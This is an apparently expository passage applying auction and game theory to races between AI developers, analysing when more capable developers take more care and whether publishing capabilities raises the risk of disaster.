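When two players' actions are substitutes, we can turn them into complements by the standard device of reversing the order of one player's actions, as Athey points out. If developer 1's rushing makes rushing less attractive to developer 2, it makes taking care more attractive. So if we count care as developer 2's higher action, the game is supermodular in actions.

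With private information, Theorem 3 also requires a higher type to favour a higher action. A strong developer 2 is more inclined to rush than a weak one, and rushing now counts as the lower action. We can meet the requirement by reversing developer 2's types as well, so that weak ranks above strong. But this swaps the two columns of the probability table, which turns the positive correlation between the developers' types into a negative one. The affiliation test then fails because its left side, 9/256, is smaller than its right side, 25/256.

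Independent types stay independent when we reverse one of them, so the reversal works in that case, provided that each developer's capability affects only its own payoff. In the resulting equilibrium, each developer rushes more as its own capability rises, so both strategies are monotone in the original order. The reversal also works if the original types are negatively correlated, as they might be when two developers compete for the same chips. It doesn't extend to three developers whose actions are all substitutes, because the other two are still substitutes for each other after we reverse one.

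*Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types* (2020) notes that independent types automatically satisfy the single-crossing condition in a class of games with two actions, so we don't need the device there.

When developers' actions are substitutes, positive correlation can stop "rush if strong" from being a best reply to itself. Consider the version of rush-or-care with the gains swapped, where rushing gains 6 against a careful rival and 2 against a rushing one. Let q be the probability that a rival has the same type as oneself. Against a rival that rushes only if strong, the net gain from rushing is 3 − 4q for a strong developer and 4q − 3 for a weak one, so "rush if strong" is a best reply to itself as long as q is no more than 3/4. At q = 0.8, a strong developer would rather take care because its rival is so likely to rush, and a weak one would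 rather rush because its rival is so likely to take care.

There is then an equilibrium in which developer 1 rushes only if it is strong and developer 2 rushes only if it is *weak*. An observer who took rushing as a sign of strength would be right about developer 1 but wrong about developer 2, even though the two have identical payoffs. The only monotone equilibria are those in which one developer rushes and the other takes care, whatever their types.

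### When only the winner pays

Consider two developers bidding for a government contract. Each promises an amount of computing power, the higher promise wins, and only the winner has to deliver. This is a first-price auction. (The safety race has something in common with it, because only the winner's safety level affects anybody's payoff.)

In Athey's Theorem 7, first-price auctions satisfy the single-crossing condition when bidders have *affiliated private values*, meaning that each knows what the prize is worth to it and these values are affiliated. Bidders may differ from one another, and they may be averse to risk. For a risk-neutral bidder with value t and bid b, the expected payoff is

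(t − b)·P(win with bid b, given t).

The margin t − b and the probability of winning are both log-supermodular. Raising the bid shrinks the margin by a smaller proportion when t is large. It also increases the probability of winning by at least as large a proportion when t is large, because a bidder with a high value expects strong rivals, against whom a low bid rarely wins. Their product, the expected payoff, is therefore log-supermodular too, so if a higher bid increases the expected payoff for one type, it does so for all higher types.

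The result is harder to extend to prizes whose value to one bidder depends on what the others know. For the general case of affiliated information, Athey's theorem covers only two bidders. Reny and Zamir (2004), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, proved that monotone equilibria exist more generally. They found that single crossing can fail only at ties between winning bids or at bids no sensible bidder would make. They ruled out such ties by choosing sets of possible bids so that no two bidders share a serious bid. The other failures don't affect the proof, because it needs single crossing only at bids a sensible bidder might make.

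Athey also assumed that the density has full support, meaning that every combination of types is possible. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed that without this assumption, affiliation does not guarantee single crossing, even when values are private. In the paper's example, bids can be 0, 1/4 or 1/2, and the two bidders' values fall into one of two clusters. Either both values lie between 1/4 and 3/8, or bidder 1's lies between 3/8 and 1/2 and bidder 2's between 7/8 and 1. Bidder 2 bids 1/4 in the first cluster and 1/2 in the second.

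If bidder 1 has value 5/16, it knows that it is in the first cluster. A bid of 1/4 ties and wins half the time, while a bid of 0 always loses, so bidder 1 strictly prefers 1/4. If its value is 7/16, it knows that bidder 2 will bid 1/2, so 0 and 1/4 both always lose and it is indifferent between them. Bidder 1 therefore loses its strict preference for the higher bid when its value rises, which violates single crossing.

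Despite this failure, a weak preference for the higher bid still carries over to higher types, so each bidder has a monotone best reply. However, the convexity step in Athey's proof needs a new argument. When the density is constant on each of finitely many blocks, two different bids can both be optimal throughout an interval of types only if both are certain to lose. Any bid between them then also loses and is equally good. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues use this to prove that a monotone equilibrium exists for every affiliated density of this kind.

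Negative correlation is a bigger problem, because it can rule out monotone equilibria even when bidders can randomise. In another of their examples, the two bidders' values are equally likely to be (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) or (1, 0), and bids are multiples of 1/10. A bidder with value 1 knows that its rival's value is 0, so a bid of 1/10 is enough to win. Under a monotone strategy, a bidder with value 1/2 must then bid at most 1/10. But its rival also has value 1/2 and bids at most 1/10, so either would gain by bidding 2/10, and no monotone equilibrium exists. An AI race could have this structure if one developer having plenty of chips means that the other is short of them.

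### When everyone's effort is sunk

Developers can't recover most of their spending on AI research whether or not they win, so an all-pay auction is the closer comparison. Athey's Theorem 7 requires independent information for all-pay auctions. The numbers below illustrate why, using a developer that is considering raising its effort from 5 to 6. When capabilities are correlated, a strong developer expects tougher competition than a weak one does, so its chance of winning is lower at each effort level.

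| | Weak developer (prize worth 10) | Strong developer (prize worth 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with effort 5 | 60% | 12% |
| Chance of winning with effort 6 | 76% | 18% |
| Net gain if only the winner pays | 4 × 0.76 − 5 × 0.60 = +0.04 | 9 × 0.18 − 10 × 0.12 = +0.42 |
| Net gain if everyone pays | 10 × 0.16 − 1 = +0.6 | 15 × 0.06 − 1 = −0.1 |

The strong developer's chance rises by half, a larger proportion than the weak developer's. The proportional increase matters if only the winner pays, because a developer that rarely wins also rarely pays. If everyone pays, the extra unit of effort costs 1 whether or not the developer wins, so the increase in percentage points matters instead, and that is 16 for the weak developer and 6 for the strong one. The weak developer wants to raise its effort and the strong one doesn't, so single crossing fails. Affiliation guarantees the ordering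 of proportional increases but not of percentage-point increases.

Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, found an extra condition that restores monotone play among identical bidders. Let v(x, y) be the expected value of the prize to a bidder whose own signal is x and whose strongest rival's signal is y, and let f(y | x) be the density of that rival's signal given x. A slight increase in effort allows a bidder to overtake rivals near some y, so its benefit is proportional to v(x, y)·f(y | x). If this product rises with x for every y, there is an equilibrium in which a bidder with signal x makes an effort of

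α(x) = ∫ v(t, t)·f(t | t) dt,

integrated from the lowest signal up to x. The first factor rises with x because a good signal is good news about the prize. The second can fall, because a good signal makes weak rivals less likely. The condition therefore requires that correlation not be too strong compared with the effect of a developer's own signal on the value of winning.

In one of their examples, two signals x and y between 0 and 1 have joint density (4/5)(1 + xy), and the prize is worth x. For the weakest possible rival, y = 0, the density f(y | x) falls from 1 to 2/3 as x goes from 0 to 1. The product of the prize's value and this density still rises, from 0 to 2/3, because the value grows faster than the density shrinks. The product also rises with x at every other y, so the condition holds.

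Monotonicity fails badly in an example by Weber. Two signals are either both between 0 and 1 or both between 1 and 2, and all such pairs are equally likely. The signals could represent the capabilities of two developers that both have old chips or both have new ones. A developer with a signal just below 1 has nearly the best signal possible with old chips, so it is almost sure to win and makes a large effort. A developer with a signal just above 1 is slightly more capable, but it knows that its rival also has new chips and is almost certainly ahead, so it makes almost no effort.

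Lu and Parreiras (2017), in *Monotone equilibrium of two-bidder all-pay auctions Redux*, give conditions for a unique monotone equilibrium when two bidders differ. Where such conditions fail, the race still has an equilibrium in randomised strategies under quite general assumptions, as Haimanko (2023) proves in *Bayesian Nash equilibrium in all-pay auctions with interdependent types*.

### A sunk-cost race with two types

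In the simplest case, we know exactly how much correlation is compatible with ordered play. Chi, Murto and Välimäki (2019), in *All-pay auctions with affiliated binary signals*, solve the all-pay auction in which each bidder is either strong or weak. With only two types, a rival could easily beat a predictable effort by exerting slightly more, so each type randomises over a range of efforts. Play is *ordered* if every effort in the strong type's range is at least as high as every effort in the weak type's range.

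Let the prize be worth v_H to a strong developer and v_L to a weak one. (This fits the earlier effort race, because halving a developer's cost of effort affects its behavior in the same way as doubling its prize.) Suppose play is ordered, and let B be the top of the weak range. A weak developer that makes no effort never wins, so its payoff is zero, and every other effort in its range must give the same payoff. At effort B it always beats a weak rival and never beats a strong one, so B = v_L·Pr(L | L), where Pr(L | L) is the probability that a weak developer's rival is weak.

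A strong developer that chooses effort B also beats only a weak rival, and its expected payoff is v_H·Pr(L | H) − B. If this were negative, it would do better to make no effort at all. Ordered play therefore requires

v_H·Pr(L | H) ≥ v_L·Pr(L | L).

Chi and colleagues prove that with affiliated types this condition is also sufficient, and that the symmetric equilibrium is unique whether or not the condition holds.

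Let v_H = 2 and v_L = 1, and suppose each developer's rival has the same type as the developer with probability q. The condition becomes 2(1 − q) ≥ q, so ordered play holds only when q ≤ 2/3.

| q | Weak developer's efforts | Strong developer's efforts | Strong developer's expected payoff | Chance that a weak developer beats a strong rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
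| 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0 to 0.67 | 0.67 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 to 0.86 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 1 in 7 |

The prize is worth more to a strong developer, but its rival is probably strong too. As q rises, weak developers also compete harder, because each expects a weak rival that it can beat. A strong developer then needs more effort to exceed the range of weak developers' efforts, and it is less likely to meet a rival in that range. Beyond q = 2/3, exceeding that range every time is no longer worthwhile, so some of the strong developer's efforts fall within it and its expected payoff is zero. If only the winner had to spend the effort it committed, the ordered equilibrium would hold at every q below 1, and a strong developer would keep an expected payoff of 1 − q.

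The breakdown is only partial. At q = 0.8, a strong developer's effort averages 1.14 and a weak developer's averages 0.43, and only a strong developer ever exerts effort above 0.86. An observer can still treat high effort as evidence of capability, but low effort no longer proves that a developer is weak.

A larger advantage makes ordered play more robust; with v_H = 4, the limit on q rises from 2/3 to 4/5. More competitors tend to make it less robust. In the shared-method example, q is 5/8, so two developers with prizes worth 2 and 1 play in order. With three developers, ordered play depends on the probability that both rivals are weak. This probability is 3/16 for a strong developer and 7/16 for a weak one, and ordered play fails because 2 × 3/16 is less than 7/16. Chi and colleagues show that if the prize is worth the same to everybody and developers differ only in their information about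 it, ordered play always fails once there are enough developers.

The strength of the correlation also matters for disclosure. *Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Affiliated Values* (Chen, Serena and Wang, 2019) compares revealing all bidders' values with concealing them, again with two possible values. Disclosure always increases bidders' expected payoffs, and it reduces their expected total effort when affiliation is low. In the two-developer race above with q = 0.6, disclosure raises a strong developer's expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.4 and cuts expected total effort from 1.5 to 1.2. The reduction comes from unequal pairs, where a weak developer that learns its rival is strong makes no effort half the time, and the strong developer no longer needs to guard against a strong rival.

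## Do more capable developers take more care or less?

In the safety race, a more capable developer can use its advantage to outperform a weaker one, to be safer, or both. When each developer knows only its own capability, performance rises with capability under very weak assumptions. Whether safety rises too depends on how the chance of winning changes with performance.

### Performance as the action

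A developer with capability x that chooses performance k is left with safety x − k. Let P(k) be its chance of winning with that performance, given its rival's strategy. Its expected payoff is

(x − k)·P(k) + L(k),

where L(k) is what it expects to get from its rival's safe victories. With independent types, neither P nor L depends on x. Raising performance from k to k′ therefore changes the payoff by

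x[P(k′) − P(k)] − [k′P(k′) − kP(k)] + [L(k′) − L(k)].

Single crossing holds because only the first term contains x, and that term grows with x as long as higher performance wins more often. It grows because winning is worth more to a more capable developer, which can reach the same performance with more safety. At performance 0.2, for example, a developer with capability 0.5 wins with safety 0.3, while one with capability 0.9 wins with safety 0.7.

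As in the effort race, this argument holds for any success function that increases in k and any rival strategy, so performance rises with capability in every equilibrium. Safety must lie between 0 and 1, so performance must lie between x − 1 and x. Both bounds rise with x, so the ordering still holds.

Lemma 1 of Emery-Xu and colleagues states the result for the logistic function. Armstrong and colleagues assumed it, harmlessly as it turns out, in their winner-takes-all race. They reasoned that a team would deliberately destroy some of its capability if having more lowered its chance of winning.

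### The race as a first-price auction

With η = 1, a developer gets nothing from its rival's victory, so L(k) disappears and the payoff is (x − k)·P(k). If the race is also winner-takes-all, this is exactly the payoff in a first-price auction. Capability is what the prize is worth to the bidder, performance is the bid, and safety is the surplus that the winner keeps. A developer that cuts safety and loses has given up nothing, just as a losing bidder pays nothing. (The race therefore escapes the difficulties of sunk effort. At η = 1, positive correlation between capabilities need not upset the ordering of performance.)

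Suppose capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, and the rival always performs at half its capability. A developer with capability x and performance k then wins if the rival's capability is below 2k, which has probability 2k/μ, so its expected payoff is (x − k)·2k/μ. This is greatest at k = x/2, so it is an equilibrium for both developers to perform at half their capability.

For example, when μ = 1, a developer with capability 0.8 that chooses safety 0.4 wins 80% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.32. Raising safety to 0.5 cuts its chance of winning to 60%, and lowering safety to 0.3 makes it certain to win, but both changes reduce its expected payoff to 0.30.

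The auction analogy has one limit. A bidder can keep any surplus it likes, but safety can't exceed 1, so developers with a capability of 2 or more all choose full safety.

### Lower enmity and more rivals

When enmity is below 1, a developer still gets something if its rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues find the equilibrium by considering a tiny cut in safety, ε. The cut costs the developer ε whenever it would have won anyway, which has probability x/μ. It also lets the developer overtake rivals that are slightly more capable. Performance rises with capability at the rate 1 − s′(x), so the chance of meeting such a rival is ε/[μ(1 − s′(x))]. Beating one of them turns a payoff of (1 − η)s into s, a gain of ηs. In equilibrium the cost and the gain balance:

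ηs(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

The solution, for any enmity above zero, is

s(x) = min(1, x/(1 + η)).

More capable developers take more care in this model, up to the point where they reach full safety. A developer with capability 0.6 chooses safety 0.3 when enmity η is 1 and 0.4 when η is 0.5. The danger comes from races in which even the winner has low capability. The winner's capability averages 2μ/3, so if μ is no more than 1 + η, the probability of disaster is 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)). At μ = 1.44, that is 36% when η is 0.5 and 49% when η is 0.9.

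With n developers, the denominator becomes 1 + η(n − 1), so a developer of given capability takes less care when it has more rivals. But more rivals also make a weak winner less likely, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this can outweigh the loss of care. With η = 0.5, going from two developers to five raises the probability of disaster from 19% to 44% when μ = 2, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when μ = 5.

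Auction theorists, for quite different reasons, have studied bidders who care about each other's surplus. In *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003) give the loser a payoff of −α times the winner's surplus. In a two-developer race, α equals enmity minus 1 (η − 1), so an ordinary auction, with α = 0, matches η = 1. Enmity below 1 makes α negative, as for two firms that each hold a stake in the other's profits. Spite (α above 0) requires enmity above 1, meaning that a developer prefers a disaster to its rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues leave that case out, but the same first-order condition applies, and at η = 2 a developer keeps only a third of its capability as safety. This fits the result in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, where Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham found that more spiteful bidders in first-price auctions bid closer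 to their true values.

Morgan and colleagues also report that people in laboratory first-price auctions consistently bid more than the standard theory predicts. The leading explanation is risk aversion, since a cautious bidder accepts a smaller surplus for a better chance of winning. This doesn't apply to the safety race, where the surplus is a probability of success instead of a sum of money, and the payoffs of 1, 1 − η and 0 already reflect attitudes to risk. Their alternative explanation, spite, does apply. If spite is the right explanation, developers would take less care than we would predict by estimating η from their material interests alone.

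### When safety rises with capability

The uniform distribution gives a tidy answer, but it hides a condition. With η = 1, a developer chooses k to maximise (x − k)·P(k), and if P is smooth, its best choice satisfies

s = x − k = P(k)/P′(k).

Since k rises with x, safety also rises with x if the ratio P/P′ rises with k. This condition is equivalent to P being *log-concave*, which means that the slope of its logarithm never increases. Each extra bit of performance must raise the chance of winning by a smaller proportion than the last. A more capable developer then gains by putting some of its extra capability into safety.

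Otherwise, a developer can take less care as it becomes more capable, as a simple example shows. Suppose that a developer's rival has performance 0 or 0.4 with equal probability, and that matching the rival is enough to win. The developer has two sensible choices. It can perform at 0, keep safety x and win half the time, for an expected payoff of x/2. Or it can perform at 0.4, keep safety x − 0.4 and always win, for a payoff of x − 0.4. The second choice is better once x exceeds 0.8. At that point the developer raises its performance from 0 to 0.4 and cuts its safety from 0.8 to 0.4, so its probability of causing a disaster if it wins rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

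Log-concavity fails because P stays at one half between 0 and 0.4 and then doubles. Luck smooths out such jumps. With the logistic success function at m = 5, P is log-concave in this example, and safety rises with capability throughout. At m = 20, P is not log-concave, and safety still drops from about 0.69 to 0.39 when capability passes 0.82.

The rival's behaviour in that example was arbitrary, but safety can also fall with capability in equilibrium. In a first-price auction with independent values from a common distribution, a bidder bids the average value of the rivals it would beat. In the race with η = 1, a developer's safety is therefore its capability minus the average capability of weaker developers. Bagnoli and Bergstrom call this quantity the "mean-advantage-over-inferiors function" and relate its rise or fall to log-concavity. If G(x) is the probability that a developer's capability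 is below x, safety at capability x is the integral of G up to x, divided by G(x). Safety rises everywhere exactly when that integral is log-concave. A log-concave density, such as the uniform or the normal, guarantees this.

A distribution with two separate clusters can violate the condition. Suppose each developer independently has old or new chips with equal probability. Its capability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.2 with old chips, and between 1 and 1.2 with new ones.

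| Capability | Performance | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The weakest developer with new chips needs very little performance to beat any rival with old ones, so it keeps nearly all its capability as safety. A stronger developer with new chips also gains from outperforming weaker new-chip developers, and it gives up safety to do so. Performance never falls as capability rises, but safety does fall among developers with new chips. An observer who learned that a developer's capability had risen from 1.0 to 1.2 should expect its system to perform better and be more dangerous.

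### Luck and the closed-form solution

Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the solution to races in which luck matters. Their Proposition 2 gives a unique symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies, with safety

s(x) = min(1, ∫ F(c)^η dc / F(x)^η),

where the integral runs from −∞ up to x. F is the distribution function of "noise-adjusted" capability c, which is capability plus the difference between two random luck terms. As decisiveness grows without limit, the luck disappears and F(c) becomes c/μ. The formula then reduces to x/(1 + η), as it should.

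Emery, Park and Trager conclude that safety rises with capability. Their proof appears in an earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which asserts that the slope of s(x) is never negative but does not explain why. The slope is never negative because F is log-concave, which is enough for their formula to rise with x at any positive enmity. F is log-concave because uniformly distributed capability and logistically distributed luck both have log-concave densities.

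However, the formula has a problem when decisiveness is finite. In the logistic contest, luck adds to *performance*, but the draft's proof adds it to the rival's *capability* and then applies the rival's strategy to the result, as if the rival chose its safety after learning its luck. Performance rises more slowly than capability when safety is also rising, so the proof understates the effect of luck.

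We can measure the error in Proposition 2 when the range of capabilities, μ, is close to zero. All developers are then equally capable and know it. In equilibrium they perform equally, so each has a chance of winning of P = 1/2, and extra performance raises that chance at a rate of P′ = m/4. With η = 1, the condition s = P/P′ gives a safety of 2/m, but Proposition 2 gives 2·ln 2/m, or about 1.39/m. At m = 10, the correct safety is 0.20 and Proposition 2 gives 0.14.

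The same article's formula for the no-information setting does give 2/m in this limit, and the two settings should agree here because no private information is left. So Proposition 2 is exact in the winner-takes-all limit but only an approximation elsewhere. This matters for any comparison of information settings that relies on it.

The error does not affect Lemma 1, because the argument for ordered performance does not use the formula. It does not affect the log-concavity condition either. At η = 1, if the distribution function of the rival's performance is log-concave, safety rises with capability at any level of decisiveness, because adding logistic luck preserves log-concavity.

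### When the loser's safety also counts

In the model so far, only the winner could cause a disaster. But a race often involves a series of risky tests by both sides. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the failed American satellite launch of December 1957, which came two months before a successful one. They therefore make overall safety a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's, where γ is between one half and 1. In the 2022 draft, Emery and colleagues suggest that γ would be close to 1 if one developer suddenly discovered the decisive algorithm. If progress were gradual, the loser's system would be nearly as powerful as the winner's, and γ would be close to one half.

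Emery-Xu and colleagues state in their Lemma 2 that performance still rises with capability in this variant. But with η = 1, a developer values its own safety only if it wins, and that safety is now only part of what protects it. In the winner-takes-all race it chooses a safety level of γx/(1 + γ), which is half its capability at γ = 1 but only a third at γ = 0.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect and compare it with air pollution. They argue that states have cut sulphur emissions much further than nitrogen oxide emissions because each state gets more of the benefit of its own sulphur cuts.

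With enmity below 1, a developer that expects to lose also has a reason to be careful, because it would get some value from its rival's safe victory, which its own carelessness could ruin. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that developers with low capability may then choose full safety, leaving moderately capable ones as the most dangerous. They argue that this adds to the overall risk because moderately capable developers win more often than the weakest do.

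Their solution has full safety below some cutoff and zero safety at the cutoff. That can't be right in a winner-takes-all race, since a developer just above the cutoff could raise its safety from almost 0 to almost 1 and still beat everybody below. They concede in a footnote to the draft that a developer with zero safety would want to deviate, and leave the matter to future work.

We can repair the winner-takes-all case by starting from the weakest possible developer. It is sure to lose, so performance is useless to it, while its safety still has some value. It therefore chooses full safety. Slightly stronger developers have some chance of winning and begin to cut safety to overtake one another. The balance between cost and gain becomes

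ηs(x)/μ = V(x)(1 − s′(x)),

where V(x) is the value to a developer of a unit of its own safety. If p = x/μ is its chance of winning, V(x) is γp + (1 − γ)(1 − η)(1 − p). With η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues use in their simulations of shared safety, the solutions are:

| Capability | Safety if only the winner's counts (γ = 1) | Safety if both count equally (γ = 0.5) |
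|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 1.08 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 1.44 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

When both developers' safety counts, care falls with capability until about a quarter of the way up the capability range, then rises. Compared with the original race, weak developers take more care and strong ones take less, and the probability of disaster rises from 49% to 61%.

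The increase occurs only when enmity is high. At η = 0.5, with everything else the same, sharing responsibility equally cuts the probability of disaster from 36% to 3%. No developer's safety falls below 0.93, because even a developer that is certain to lose bears a quarter of the harm from any cut it makes to safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues' conclusion, that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more, holds in the winner-takes-all race with private information only when the developers would gain little from each other's success.

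## Does making capabilities public make the safety race more dangerous?

In the winner-takes-all race with private information, a developer with capability x chooses safety x/(1 + η), or full safety if that exceeds 1. To judge how publishing capabilities would change this race, we need to solve it with everyone's capability public. The no-information setting, where developers don't know even their own capability, is also worth solving because Armstrong and colleagues found it the safest of the three.

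### When nobody knows its own capability

Developers that don't know their capability can't adjust their safety to it. In a symmetric equilibrium, both therefore choose the same safety s, and each wins half the time. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now wins with less safety, so the cut costs ε/2. The cut also lets it beat a rival that is ahead by less than ε. The probability of facing such a rival is ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth ηs. Cost and gain balance when ηs/μ = 1/2, which gives

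s = min(1, μ/(2η)).

At μ = 1 and η = 1, both developers choose safety 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. Once μ reaches 2η, both choose full safety, and the probability of disaster is zero.

In the private race, no developer chooses safety above μ/(2η). The most capable developer possible, with x = μ, chooses μ/(1 + η), which can't exceed that bound because η is at most 1, and everyone weaker chooses less. Safety starts to fall when weak developers learn that they are weak. A developer near the bottom of the range hardly ever wins, so it loses almost nothing in expectation by cutting safety, and it cuts deeply. Stronger developers then have to give up safety to stay ahead.

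### When everyone's capability is public

Let Δ be the gap in capability between the leader and the laggard. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then gets a payoff of about s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win gives it (1 − η)s. It prefers to lose as long as s is no more than Δ/η, so the leader can afford safety of

min(1, Δ/η).

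According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the laggard chooses 1 − η times as much safety as the leader. For example, with capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 and enmity η of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the laggard's is 0.1. Both perform at 0.4, and the leader wins the tie. If the leader chose any more safety, the laggard would win.

When enmity is below 1, the winner-takes-all race has other equilibria besides this one. In the same example, the laggard could drop its safety to 0 and perform at 0.5, which would force the leader down to safety 0.1. Neither could then gain by changing its choice. But if the laggard had any chance of winning, it would want to be safer, because it would rather the leader won safely than win recklessly itself. A little luck in the race gives it that chance and so removes such equilibria. Emery-Xu and colleagues state that the public race has a single equilibrium at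 any finite decisiveness, and as luck disappears, the leader's safety in that equilibrium tends to Δ/η.

Publication also means that higher capability doesn't always bring higher performance. If the leader's capability rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while the laggard's stays at 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and its performance falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The laggard is now further behind and concedes more readily, so the leader needs less performance to win. Under private information, performance always rises with capability, but only because the rival can't see the improvement.

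### The three settings compared

The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's average safety. In the private race, it is 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)) for μ up to 1 + η, and (1 + η)²/(3μ²) beyond that. In the public race, we average the probability over the possible gaps Δ, which have density 2(μ − Δ)/μ², so small gaps are the most likely. This gives 1 − μ/(3η) for μ up to η, and η/μ − η²/(3μ²) beyond that.

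| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (η) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.556 | 0.417 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.417 |

Making private capabilities public lowers the risk by 14 percentage points in the top row, leaves it unchanged in the middle row and raises it by 8 points in the bottom row. In all three rows, the private race has the same kind of equilibrium, in which each developer's performance and safety both rise with its own capability. Knowing that strategies are monotone is therefore not enough to tell whether publication would lower the risk.

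The no-information setting is at least as safe as the public one in every winner-takes-all race. In the public setting, the average gap is μ/3, so the leader's average safety would be μ/(3η) without the cap at 1, and the cap can only reduce that. Developers without information choose the lower of μ/(2η) and full safety. In their 2022 draft, Emery and colleagues make the same claim for races with luck, but support it with graphs for extreme parameter values instead of a proof.

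The developers would rank the settings in the same order as a regulator if they had to choose before learning anything. Each wins half the time, and receives the winner's safety s if it wins and (1 − η)s if it loses. Its expected payoff is therefore (1 − η/2) times the winner's average safety, so whatever makes the race safer makes both developers better off on average.

### Why the risks tie at full enmity

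Auction theory explains the tie in the middle row. With η = 1, the private race is a first-price auction, with capability as the value and performance as the bid. In the public race, the leader's safety is Δ, so its performance equals its rival's capability. This is the outcome of a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest value.

The *revenue equivalence theorem*, which dates back to William Vickrey's work in 1961, implies that the two auctions raise the same revenue on average. It applies when bidders are risk-neutral, their values are independent and come from the same distribution, the bidder with the highest value wins in both auctions, and a bidder with the lowest possible value expects no gain. In the race, "revenue" is the winner's performance. The same developer wins in both settings, so if its average performance is the same, its average safety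 must be too.

For example, a developer with capability 0.8 chooses safety 0.4 in the private race, whoever its rival is. In the public race, its safety when it wins is 0.8 minus the rival's capability. That capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, so the developer's safety averages 0.4, the same as in the private race. The tie holds at η = 1 for every μ up to 1.

### Why publication hurts when capabilities vary more

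Safety cannot exceed 1, and this cap lowers the leader's average safety only in the public race. Without it, the average at μ = 2 and η = 1 would still be 2/3 in both settings. Under private information, safety is x/2, which never exceeds 1. Under public information, safety equals the gap up to a maximum of 1, and the gap exceeds 1 in a quarter of races. If the leader is 1.6 ahead, the last 0.6 of its advantage adds no safety.

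These wasted advantages average 1/12 over all races, which reduces the leader's average safety from 0.667 to 0.583 and accounts for the whole difference in risk. Publication leads to very little safety when the developers are close and more than enough when they are far apart. The surplus in lopsided races can't make up for the shortage in close ones.

Publication multiplies the risk by a larger factor as capability becomes more important. At μ = 2, the public race is 1.25 times as risky as the private one. At μ = 10, it is about seven times as risky, with a risk of 9.7% against 1.3%. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a dangerous winner in the private race must have low capability, so it can win only if its rival is weak too. The probability that both are weak falls as 1/μ². In the public race, the two only have to be close in capability, and the probability of that falls only as 1/μ.

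With more developers, the gap between the top two tends to be smaller, so the cap matters less. With five developers at μ = 2 and η = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 66.7% in the private race and 67.2% in the public one. The risk without information is 60%, while for two developers it is zero.

### Why lower enmity favours publicity

If we ignore the cap, the winner's average safety is 2μ/(3(1 + η)) in the private race and μ/(3η) in the public one. The ratio of the public average to the private average is therefore (1 + η)/(2η), which is 1 at full enmity (η = 1), 1.5 at η = 0.5 and 3 at η = 0.2.

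A developer with low enmity is fairly content to let a more capable rival win safely, if it knows it has one. In the public race, the laggard knows it is behind, and the leader knows how safe it can be before the laggard starts cutting safety to compete. In the private race, neither knows this. A weak developer keeps cutting safety in case its rival is about equally capable, even when the rival is actually far ahead and the weak developer would have been content to let it win. At μ = 1 and η = 0.1, the risk is 39% in the private race and 10% in the public one.

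A leader with capability 0.6 and enmity 0.5 chooses safety 0.4 if capabilities are private. If they are public, it chooses 0.2 against a rival with capability 0.5 and 0.8 against a rival with capability 0.2. A leader with capability x and enmity η chooses more safety when capabilities are public if its rival's capability is below x/(1 + η), which is 0.4 in this example. The probability that a leader's rival is below this threshold is 1/(1 + η), which is two thirds at η = 0.5 and one half at η = 1.

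This advantage depends on the laggard's restraint. In the most dangerous of the other equilibria described above, the laggard takes no precautions and the leader's safety is only Δ, however low enmity is. At μ = 1 and η = 0.5, the risk in the public race would then be 67% instead of 42%, so publication would raise the risk.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's claim

*Racing to the precipice* states in its abstract that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The paper presents this result as an example of an *information hazard*, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of its authors, had earlier coined for true information whose spread can cause harm. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe the earlier model as showing that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

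In their more careful full analysis, Armstrong and colleagues found that having no information is always safer than having public or private information, but that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. They therefore suggested encouraging teams to share what they know in those cases, and to keep it secret when capability matters more or enmity is higher. They also warned that secrecy can undermine the trust needed for an agreement. At full enmity, they call the private race safer than the public one, which is true when μ is above 1, but the two are equally safe when μ is below 1.

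So the claim holds when developers go from no information to private information, but it doesn't always hold when private information becomes public. The second step matters more for disclosure policy, because a regulator can rarely stop developers from learning how capable their own systems are.

### Where the sign changes

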